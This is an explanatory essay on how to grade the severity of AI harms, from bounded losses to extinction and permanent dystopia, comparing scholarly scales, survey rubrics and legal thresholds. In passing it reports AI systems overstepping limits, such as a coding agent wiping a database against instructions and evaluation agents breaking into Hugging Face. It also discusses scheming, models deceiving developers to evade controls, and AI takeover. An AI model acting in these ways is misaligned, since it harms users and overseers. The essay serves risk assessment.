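# How Bad AI Outcomes Could Be: Grading Harms from Limited Losses to Extinction, Disempowerment and Dystopia

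## What a severity scale for AI harms measures

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm on very different scales. Self-driving cars have crashed, and biased hiring software has put some applicants at a disadvantage. Researchers also take seriously the possibility that future AI systems could help someone start a pandemic, or could themselves seize control of the world from humans or kill everyone. A severity scale ranks such outcomes from least bad to worst, so that people can decide which deserve the most effort. Severity means how bad an outcome would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is.

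The hard part is deciding what makes one outcome worse than another. The natural first answer is the number of deaths, and for comparing two earthquakes it does well enough. Seven invented cases show where it fails:

1. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) mount a cyberattack that kills 60 people and costs $2 billion.
2. Someone uses AI to help create a pandemic. It kills a tenth of humanity, after which civilisation recovers.
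3. Civilisation collapses. Ninety-nine per cent of humanity dies, and the survivors may never rebuild.
4. AI systems take control of the world against the will of humans, and all humans die.
5. AI systems take control in the same way, but humans live on in comfort. They never regain control.
6. A dictatorship uses AI to enforce its rule over the whole world, permanently.
7. Humanity stays free and grows rich, but its future realises only a tenth of the value that it could have achieved.

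Of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, case 1 kills 60, case 2 about 800 million, case 3 about 7.9 billion and case 4 all of them. Cases 5 and 7 need not kill anybody, and a dictatorship with good enough surveillance might not kill many people either. Ranking the cases by deaths therefore makes the permanent loss of human control less severe than a cyberattack that kills 60 people, which is hard to believe. It also makes case 4 only about one per cent worse than case 3, even though the 80 million or so survivors in case 3 could have descendants. Counting money as well doesn't solve the problem, since everyone in case 7 is rich.

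*Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an essay on how the field's main terms overlap, discusses "desired dystopias", in which a large part of the population favours what is happening, perhaps because it shares a deeply flawed ideology. Deaths need not rise at any point in such a disaster, and perhaps nobody alive at the time would recognise that anything had gone wrong.

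### Severity, scope and probability

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described the size of a risk by three quantities. Scope is the number of people at risk (his later work adds the number of generations). Intensity is how badly each of those people would fare. Probability is how likely the outcome is, on the best estimate available at the time. Bostrom later renamed intensity "severity", but it is clearer to keep "intensity" for the harm to each person and use "severity" for the badness of the whole outcome, which depends on both scope and intensity.

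A severity scale has to leave out probability, and the first atomic bomb test in 1945 shows why. Before the test, some people worried that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project's scientists, ordered a study of the question. Physicists now know that the reaction was impossible. The estimated probability fell to zero, but the outcome's severity stayed the same, because a burning atmosphere would have been just as bad as people feared. A scale that combined the two would have had to move the same outcome from the top to the bottom as the calculations came in. Bostrom wants all three quantities in the end, because the seriousness of a *risk* depends on how likely it is, but grading the outcomes comes first.

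### Bostrom's grid

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) arranges harms in a grid by scope and intensity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, reprints the grid as a guide to harms from AI. Its five rows show whom an outcome affects, from a single person up to "pan-generational", which means all or almost all future generations. Its columns show how badly the outcome affects them. An imperceptible harm is one that people barely notice. An endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin quality of life. A crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. The examples below are Bostrom's.

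| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal: one person | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local: a region or a distinct group | One extra vehicle in traffic | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global: all or much of the living population | Warming of 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived world tyranny |
| Trans-generational: numerous generations | Loss of one beetle species | Dark age | Ageing |
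| Pan-generational: all or almost all future generations | Loss of one Picasso | Loss of cultural heritage | Existential risk |

Existential risk occupies the bottom right corner of this table. Equally probable risks are more serious the closer they are to that corner. Bostrom points out that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely show up on a graph of world population. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he argues that an existential catastrophe would be far worse, partly because of the number of people who would die but mainly because it would destroy the future.

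The grid leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. It ranks a genocide as worse than a recession in one country, because the two have the same scope and the genocide is more intense. But a genocide is more intense than a dark age and narrower in scope, so the grid doesn't determine which is worse. Ranking all outcomes on a single scale requires a rule for weighing scope against intensity, and most of the ethical judgment goes into choosing that rule.

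A harm can be crushing without killing anyone. In 2002 Bostrom used a smaller grid of six boxes, with "terminal" where he later wrote "crushing", and his examples of terminal harms included a life sentence in prison and permanent enslavement. Case 5, the comfortable takeover, can fall in different columns under his 2002 and 2013 wordings, even though they look interchangeable. The 2013 wording is about quality of life, which might be excellent in case 5. Under the 2002 wording, a harm is terminal if people irreversibly lose much of their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to, as someone who aspires to a say in the future would in case 5.

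In his older grid, from 2002, Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as an endurable global risk, on the grounds that humanity could eventually recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects on moral grounds to setting the bar for existential risk so high that mass suffering on a planetary scale falls below it. Bostrom had partly anticipated this objection. He called such an empire extremely horrible, denied that "endurable" means acceptable, and noted that the same event could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. His 2013 grid goes further and puts a short-lived world tyranny in the crushing column, because duration has largely moved to the scope axis. A brief tyranny now ranks below an existential catastrophe because it is brief, no longer because it is classed as endurable. That seems the better arrangement, and it suggests grading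 an event for humanity as a whole and then separately for the people it hits hardest.

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, found a flaw in the scope axis itself. Personal, local and global describe how widely a harm spreads at one time, while trans-generational describes how long it goes on, and the two can combine freely. The bombing of Hiroshima was local, yet several generations have lived with its effects. A survivable mutation in the cells that form eggs or sperm affects one person now and possibly many descendants. Torres's remedy is to ask separately how many people an event affects at a given moment and how many it affects over time. A scale builder should probably adopt it, since the cost is one extra column. (Bostrom mentions two further extensions: a "cosmic" scope, and a "hellish" intensity for conditions worse than death.)

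### Two lists of permanent catastrophes

Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines it as the risk of an existential catastrophe, which is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. By potential he means all the futures that remain open to humanity. A new dark age, however terrible, falls outside Ord's definition if humanity can recover from it.

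In 2013 Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. The classes depend on the idea of technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest anyone could feasibly reach.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there.
- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there, but in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right.
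- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

Ord instead has three types, sorted by the kind of world that remains. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves one without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives, but in a terrible form with little or no value and no way out. Most of Bostrom's subclasses roughly correspond to one of these types.

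| Bostrom's class | Form it takes | Nearest of Ord's types |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Early death of humanity | Extinction |
| Permanent stagnation | Collapse without recovery | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Permanent stagnation | Repeated collapse and recovery, ending in extinction | Between collapse and extinction |
| Permanent stagnation | Progress levels off far below maturity | Dystopia, if life there has little value |
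| Flawed realisation | Mature technology, badly used | Dystopia, if little value results |
| Flawed realisation | A good start that is bound to decay | Depends on what remains |
| Subsequent ruination | A sound start, then a later disaster | Any of the three |

Ord's list is easier to use for grading an outcome, because an assessor can see whether people and civilisation remain without judging how close technology has come to its limits. But an assessor using it could overlook that a future may go wrong by falling far short of what was possible, even with no collapse and no tyrant. Bostrom's list draws attention to this possibility.

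The lists classify two of the test cases differently. In case 4 all humans die, which is extinction on Ord's list. But Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general, and the AI systems that took over might qualify. If they do, case 4 is a flawed realisation on his list. Bostrom gives a similar example, in which machines replace biological intelligence but have no conscious experience, so the future is wealthy but no one is there to experience it.

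Case 7 is the free and rich future that realises a tenth of what was achievable. A tenth seems to count as the "small part" in Bostrom's definition of a flawed realisation, provided that nobody can later correct the shortfall. Yet few people would call it a dystopia, and Ord's phrase "little or no value" does not fit it. How the case is classified depends on whether we measure the loss by what humanity could still do or by what it can be expected to do. Greaves examines this choice among rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

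Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to defining existential risk by lost value. They argue that this builds in utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not hold. (Utilitarians judge actions by the total wellbeing that results; transhumanists favour using technology to change human nature.) The objection has force, but it applies to some classes more than others. Bostrom himself says that purely descriptive criteria can identify extinction and stagnation, whereas identifying flawed realisation and subsequent ruination requires a value judgement. People with very different ethics can agree that case 4 has killed everyone but may disagree about whether case 7 is a catastrophe, so a scale that includes case 7 should state the standard of value behind the grade.

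### Three users, three scales

An incident investigator grades events that have already happened, so the grade doesn't need to account for probability. Grey and Segerie cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Bostrom's grid is almost useless for grading such cases, because an attack that kills 60 people and one that kills 60,000 can both fall in the box for local and crushing harms. The investigator needs a scale with many small steps at the low end and a rule for grading near misses.

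A regulator needs thresholds that trigger duties before harm occurs. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when the event would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. "Affect" covers mass unemployment as well as death. A regulator who copied the figure without specifying which effects count would have a threshold that lawyers could read in opposite ways.

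People who set priorities for the long term need the fine divisions at the top. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, give a looser version, on which improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". For a longtermist, the gap between case 2 and case 3 may matter more than any gap below it, because civilisation recovers in case 2 but may never recover in case 3. Bostrom's rule, which he calls maxipok, has only two grades. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The pandemic in case 2, with 800 million dead, therefore counts as OK. Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb for setting priorities, and investigators and regulators could not work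 with it.

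## Grading bounded harms by deaths, money and damaged institutions

A bounded harm is a loss, however large, that ends and leaves humanity's long-term future open. Case 1 (the cyberattack that kills 60 people) and case 2 (the pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity before civilisation recovers) are both bounded. Investigators, regulators and AI companies already have scales for such harms. Most of these scales count deaths and financial losses, and a few also describe damage to rights, elections and public trust.

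### A rubric with five levels

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do by 2030. To make the answers comparable, they gave every expert the same rubric, with five levels of severity and ten areas of harm. They adapted it from scales by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and by the researcher Simon Mylius. Five areas are shown here, and the others are property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, and human and civil rights.

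| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption | Slight irregularities at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power cut | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
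| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Hospitals unable to function | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide internet blackout | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Multiple countries without power | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

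This rubric has no level for a loss of $50 billion, because level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. The property column has the same gap. In the draft, level 5 began at $10 billion, but six experts who tested it while thinking aloud objected that this was too low, since some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The researchers raised the floor of level 5 but left level 4 where it was, because they thought a sixth level would ask too much of the experts for too little extra precision. Anyone who borrows the rubric can close the gap by extending level 4 to $100 billion.

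The levels also cover wider ranges in some columns than in others. Levels 2, 3 and 4 of the financial column each cover a hundredfold range, but level 4 of the physical column covers a ten-thousandfold range, from about 100 deaths to a million. An attack that kills 150 people gets the same grade as a famine that kills 900,000, so level 4 is as coarse for an incident investigator as Bostrom's grid.

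Case 1's 60 deaths put it at level 3, but its $2 billion cost puts it at level 4, and the rubric has no rule for combining columns. The simplest rule is to take the highest grade in any column, which makes case 1 severe. Case 2 is catastrophic on any reading of the rubric, because it has 800 times as many deaths as the top level requires.

### What the experts concluded

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five levels. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are ("business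 as usual"), and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Their average estimate was 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities, 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, 18 per cent for the concentration of power, 16.6 per cent for competition between developers and 12.8 per cent for false information. Pragmatic efforts lowered every risk by an average of 0.36 to 0.53 of a level, but five risks stayed above 10 per cent and none of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12 per cent. The concentration of power was at 11 per cent, as was inequality and unemployment.

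A figure of 21.5 per cent is the average probability that the experts assigned to catastrophe, not the share of experts who predicted one, although the online dashboard for the results, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View*, describes its bars as the "percentage who chose Catastrophic". An outcome counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts did not have to specify which of these they had in mind, so the results do not give the probability of a million deaths.

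The experts' written comments show how much this left open. One, discussing biased AI decisions, doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost under $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years, so many small losses could reach the top level without any single disaster. Another asked what the harm should be compared with. Some statistical estimates of kidney function overrate the health of certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. An assessor could count all of those deaths, or only the extra deaths beyond those expected with whatever test doctors would otherwise have used. The rubric doesn't settle this question, which applies to any scale that counts deaths.

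The result also depends on where the top level begins. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as about 800 million deaths and produced probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. They attribute the difference from their own results partly to this higher threshold. They also concede that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The study is better evidence of which risks its panel considers worst than of how likely a disaster is.

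### Thresholds in law

A legal threshold has a simpler purpose than a rubric because it only has to determine whether a duty applies. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both require large AI developers to assess and report on "catastrophic risk". According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things, listed in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no human oversight, a cyberattack or an act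 that would be murder, assault or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The version of New York's law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 set the threshold at 100 people. Comparisons from that month, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), still list New York at 100 and California at 50. Hochul signed an amendment in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and the two states now use the same definition (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

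Case 1 meets the current test on deaths if the agents had no human oversight. It would have failed New York's original test on deaths and qualified only on cost. An assessor has to break down the $2 billion before comparing it with the threshold, because both laws count damage to property, and much of the cost of a cyberattack may be lost business. New York also explicitly excludes falls in share prices, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

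The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a much lower bar for what it calls a "serious incident". A single death qualifies, as does serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The definition has no dollar figure, and it includes rights violations, which the two American laws don't cover. A low bar makes sense for a duty to report, since a regulator wants to hear about problems while they are small. But the category can't be used to grade harms, because it includes both a single fatal misdiagnosis and the pandemic in case 2.

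### Thresholds set by developers

AI companies face the same choice when they promise that a model will not cause "severe harm". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined this as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind declined to set a number. Its researchers wrote in a 2025 paper on AI safety that an ordinary self-driving car crash is not severe, since fatal crashes happen regularly, and that a permanent destruction of humanity clearly is. They argued that society should decide where the line falls between the two.

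That modesty is reasonable for a company with no mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear, but it makes the company's safety claims hard to check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of a document in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The reviewers had to invent a threshold for severe harm before they could start. They chose losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident, partly because Britain's National Protective Security Authority uses similar numbers for its "severe" level.

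The choice of threshold affected their verdict. Google DeepMind's argument assumed that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause it. Barrett and colleagues replied with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a security company's faulty update, with no stealth involved, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. This is a clear counterexample if severe harm starts at $1 billion, but not if it starts at hundreds of billions. The dispute between Google DeepMind and its reviewers is partly about how oversight works and partly about the threshold for severe harm, which Google DeepMind did not specify.

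### How many dollars equal a death?

A threshold set at either a number of deaths or an amount of money implies an exchange rate, which is the amount of money divided by the number of deaths. The table also includes a question that Saeri and colleagues cite for comparison, from the forecasting website Metaculus, on whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

| Threshold | Money | People | Implied rate per person |
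|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic | $100 billion | 1 million deaths | $100,000 |
| Saeri and colleagues, severe | $100 million | 100 casualties | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as first signed | $1 billion | 100 killed or seriously injured | $10 million |
| Barrett and colleagues, severe | $1 billion | 100 deaths | $10 million |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | $1 billion | 50 killed or seriously injured | $20 million |
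| OpenAI, April 2025 | Hundreds of billions | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Around $100 million |
| Metaculus question | $200 billion | 1,000 deaths | $200 million |

The highest rate is 2,000 times the lowest. A threshold often has one test to catch deadly events and another to catch expensive ones, and the people who choose the numbers may never have compared the two, so the gap doesn't mean that the forecasters value human life that much more than the survey team does. The mismatch does little harm in a law, because an event that passes either test triggers the same duty. But putting two events on the same level of a severity scale implies that they are about equally bad, and few people would accept that losing $100 billion is as bad as losing a million lives.

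The US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at about $13 million for cost-benefit analysis in 2023. The thresholds in the two state laws imply a similar value per death, but the top level of the Delphi rubric implies only $100,000, less than a hundredth as much. At $13 million a death, $100 billion is equivalent to roughly 7,700 deaths, and a million deaths to $13 trillion. Financial losses can therefore reach the top level far more easily than deaths can, which is another reason not to read the study's percentages as forecasts of mass death. The draft's $10 billion floor would have made the mismatch even larger, at $10,000 a death.

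The exchange rate also determines whether case 1 counts mainly as a financial loss or as a loss of life. At $100,000 a death, its 60 deaths add $6 million to the $2 billion financial loss, or 0.3 per cent of the total. At $20 million a death they add $1.2 billion, a little over a third of the total. At $200 million they add $12 billion, which is most of it.

A scale builder should choose the rate openly and then derive the dollar bands from the death bands. Doing this would have shown the Delphi team that $100 billion and a million deaths don't match. People who refuse to put a price on a life can report the columns separately and leave case 1 as "substantial in deaths, severe in cost", but they then can't rank it against an event that kills 200 people and costs very little.

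### A scale that converts everything to money

In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) grade harms from loss of control in dollars alone. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The team searched 130 works and found 40 such scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. They plotted those 12 by severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harmful process it has started.

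Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, with $1 at 0 and $550 trillion at 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Two lines divide the plot. The lower one is at $1.4 billion. A 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. They call anything below the line a "deviation", such as the recent case of a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its user had told it not to change anything. Events above the line that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, are "bounded" loss of control. Above the upper line is "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are extinction. None costs less than $30 billion, so people who write concrete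 loss-of-control scenarios seem to have in mind something much larger than today's accidents.

If the agents in case 1 had escaped their operators' control, the attack would score 63, just above the lower line at 62. These scores are further from the top than they look, because the cost rises by a factor of about 390,000 from 62 to 100.

Persistence is worth measuring because an event that people can stop in an hour is less dangerous than an otherwise similar one that they can't. But the team couldn't estimate it separately for most scenarios, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes. Every point therefore lies on one diagonal line, and the plot contains no more information than a list of costs. It can't show an event that does little financial damage but is impossible to stop. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that money is an imperfect stand-in and suggest measures of health or wellbeing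 as possible replacements. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain, which excludes the comfortable takeover in case 5.

Money fails most clearly as a measure of the largest harms. It is useful for comparing a blackout with a data breach, but not a pandemic with human extinction. The Playbook's mark for extinction is $550 trillion, or about $69,000 for each of 8 billion people. Case 2 is a pandemic that kills 800 million people and from which humanity recovers. At $13 million a death, its loss would be about $10,400 trillion, some 19 times the mark for extinction.

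### Harm done and harm that could have followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation the following month. One way to grade such an event is to count the harm done, such as the data exposed, the services interrupted and the cost of the clean-up. Another is to ask what might have happened if the agents had gone further. Many organisations download files from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered those files could have caused harm far beyond the company.

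Most incident scales record only the harm done. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* grades reports in the AI Incident Database on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in 13 categories. Ten come from the Georgetown centre's taxonomy, and the tracker adds psychological harm, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs, and the sexual exploitation of children. A language model assigns the grades. According to the project, the model's grades match a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' grades match each other, but the supporting article has not yet been published. In each category, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a near miss that could have killed thousands gets the same grade for physical harm as an incident that put nobody in physical danger.

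Near misses still matter. Stix and colleagues suggest that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse. The list of "critical safety incidents" in New York's law includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

A workable rule is to grade the harm done first, then separately grade the worst outcome that could plausibly have followed if one more named safeguard had failed. The grades should stay separate because almost any incident looks catastrophic once an assessor imagines enough further failures. For the Hugging Face breach, the second grade might assume that nobody detected altered files before other companies installed them. People can then argue about that assumption without disputing what happened.

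### Diffuse harms, rights and trust

Some harms have no single incident to grade. The AI Incident Tracker states that it misses harms that build up across many events, such as workers losing their jobs to AI. The thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act also miss such harms, because the deaths or damage must come from one incident. A medical AI system whose small errors killed one extra patient a week in each of 200 hospitals would kill more than 10,000 people in a year, but no single incident would come near the threshold of 50 deaths. The Delphi study handles this better, since its experts judged each risk over five years rather than event by event. However, the study can't distinguish one great disaster from thousands of small losses, which call for different responses.

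Damage to institutions is also hard to grade, because it has no natural unit. The Delphi rubric describes it in words, and assessors have to treat the words and numbers at each level as equivalent. Saeri and colleagues themselves ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression. The rubric implies 1 to 99, since it places both at level 3, but nobody reached that figure by argument.

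The mismatch grows towards the top of the scale. Level 5 puts authoritarian lock-in, an arrangement of power so stable that it may last indefinitely, beside a million deaths, though the researchers warn that it might belong nearer to 100 million. The infrastructure column errs in the opposite direction, since its example for level 5 is multiple countries without power. Read literally, that example would put the April 2025 blackout, which hit Spain and Portugal for most of a day, at the same level as human extinction.

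Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to name the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth by that measure but twentieth by severity. The experts may have cared about something the rubric leaves out, such as people's gradual dependence on machines. But the comparison is imperfect, because everyone could choose from the whole list of concerns, whereas only those with relevant expertise rated severity.

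### Where a global catastrophe begins

Writers on global catastrophes set a much higher threshold than lawmakers do, but disagree about where it should be. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would qualify and that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not. They left the range in between open. Their upper figures imply $1 million a death. Others require the deaths of a tenth of humanity. A US statute that Stix and colleagues quote refers to events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", without giving a number.

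The 1918 influenza pandemic shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Grey and Segerie put its death toll at 50 to 100 million and cite it as an example of a catastrophic event, which they define as one affecting roughly a tenth of the world's population. It killed only about 3 to 5 per cent of the people then alive, so it meets their definition only if people who fell ill and survived count as affected. It easily passes a threshold of 10 million deaths. That is the better place to start a "global catastrophe" level, because requiring the deaths of a tenth of humanity would exclude the deadliest pandemic of the twentieth century. The higher cut-off can then mark the start of a further level.

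On a scale built this way, case 1 is still rated severe, and case 2 just reaches the level for the loss of a tenth of humanity. The Delphi rubric puts case 2 on the same level as both an event that kills 1.1 million people and human extinction, so it does not rank a world that recovers above a world without people. Adding more death bands solves only part of this problem, because cases 2 and 3 also differ in whether civilisation recovers, and a permanent dictatorship need not kill many people. The scale therefore needs a separate column for permanence, which assessors fill in without considering the number of deaths.

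## Deciding whether a catastrophe is permanent

In case 3, civilisation collapses, 99 per cent of humanity dies, and the survivors may never rebuild. The catastrophe is permanent only if nobody ever rebuilds, because the future that is open to us now would then be lost as well. If the survivors' descendants rebuild within a thousand years, they could still have roughly that future, even though the death toll is the same.

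Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, allow that even a civilisation-scale disaster may not be existential. Whether it is depends on whether humans survive, whether they keep or can restore enough of civilisation, and whether they keep or can regain a meaningful say in their future. But an assessor usually has to grade a catastrophe before anyone knows whether it will last, so a usable definition must allow for that uncertainty. Greaves examines four candidate definitions.

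### Four candidate definitions

The simplest candidate definition of existential catastrophe counts only the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. ("Premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does.) This is too narrow because it leaves out a war or pandemic that permanently reduces humanity to a small population at subsistence level, a totalitarian regime with permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people Earth can support. Greaves's other candidates cover these cases by counting any catastrophe that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This comparison works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which some ethical views deny.

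On the second candidate, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is whatever would be lost if everyone died painlessly today. Suppose a dictatorship uses AI to take over the world and looks certain to last, but happens to fall after 20 years. On this definition, the takeover was never an existential catastrophe, though nobody could have known that at the time.

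The definition can also classify too many events as existential catastrophes. For example, helping a pedestrian across a road could slightly change who meets whom, and so who is later born, and lead a century later to a permanent dictatorship. Helping the pedestrian would then count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this odd but not obviously wrong, since refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster, so nobody has a reason to stop helping pedestrians. Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself would exclude this case, but it would also exclude extinction and permanent takeover, because most of what makes them so bad lies in the centuries afterwards.

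The third candidate uses expected value instead of actual value. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A takeover that is 95 per cent likely to be permanent is then an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, even if people later happen to regain control. Helping a pedestrian isn't one, because nobody has any reason to expect harm from it.

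The fourth candidate, which Bostrom and Ord use in slightly different words, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves asks what "potential" could mean here. If it means the best future that is still possible, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown destroys none of it, because that future could still happen. Strictly speaking, hardly anything ever becomes impossible, since even an extinct humanity could be reassembled by a quantum fluctuation. Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. But this reading assumes good conduct, and people worry about outcomes such as permanent dictatorship precisely because they don't expect humanity to act that well.

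The remaining option is to weigh every possible future by its probability, which is expected value again. Greaves therefore thinks that the third and fourth definitions coincide once "potential" has its proper meaning. If people did overthrow the dictatorship, despite having only a 1 per cent chance, she would describe the sequence as an existential catastrophe followed by an existential "eucatastrophe", an event as good as the catastrophe was bad.

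### Whose probabilities?

Expected value depends on whose probabilities are used. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly the assessor's evidence supports each outcome. The natural definition of a catastrophe, as an event that makes these probabilities sharply worse, fails for extinction because no assessor is left to become more pessimistic.

She proposes instead to start from the evidence before the event and ask what would follow if the event happened. She tests this on a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, although only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else's evidence gives permanence a probability of 10 per cent, so they reasonably hope to overthrow the regime. Then they discover that it is permanent. If they simply update on the discovery, the probability jumps to nearly 100 per cent and the expected value of the future collapses, so the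 discovery itself would count as an existential catastrophe. That seems wrong, because the regime did the damage when it took over.

Greaves's solution is a procedure called counterfactual imaging. The assessor asks what would be the case if the discovery happened, while holding fixed everything that the discovery does not cause. Finding evidence of permanence doesn't make a regime permanent, so the probability stays at 10 per cent and the discovery is not a catastrophe. The takeover does cause what follows it, so it still counts. In symbols, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

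E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where V is the total value of what happens, E is its expected value on the evidence before C, and X is immediate, painless extinction. The bracket on the right is the expected value of humanity's future. The number α sets how large a share of it has to go; Greaves suggests 90 per cent but would also accept 50.

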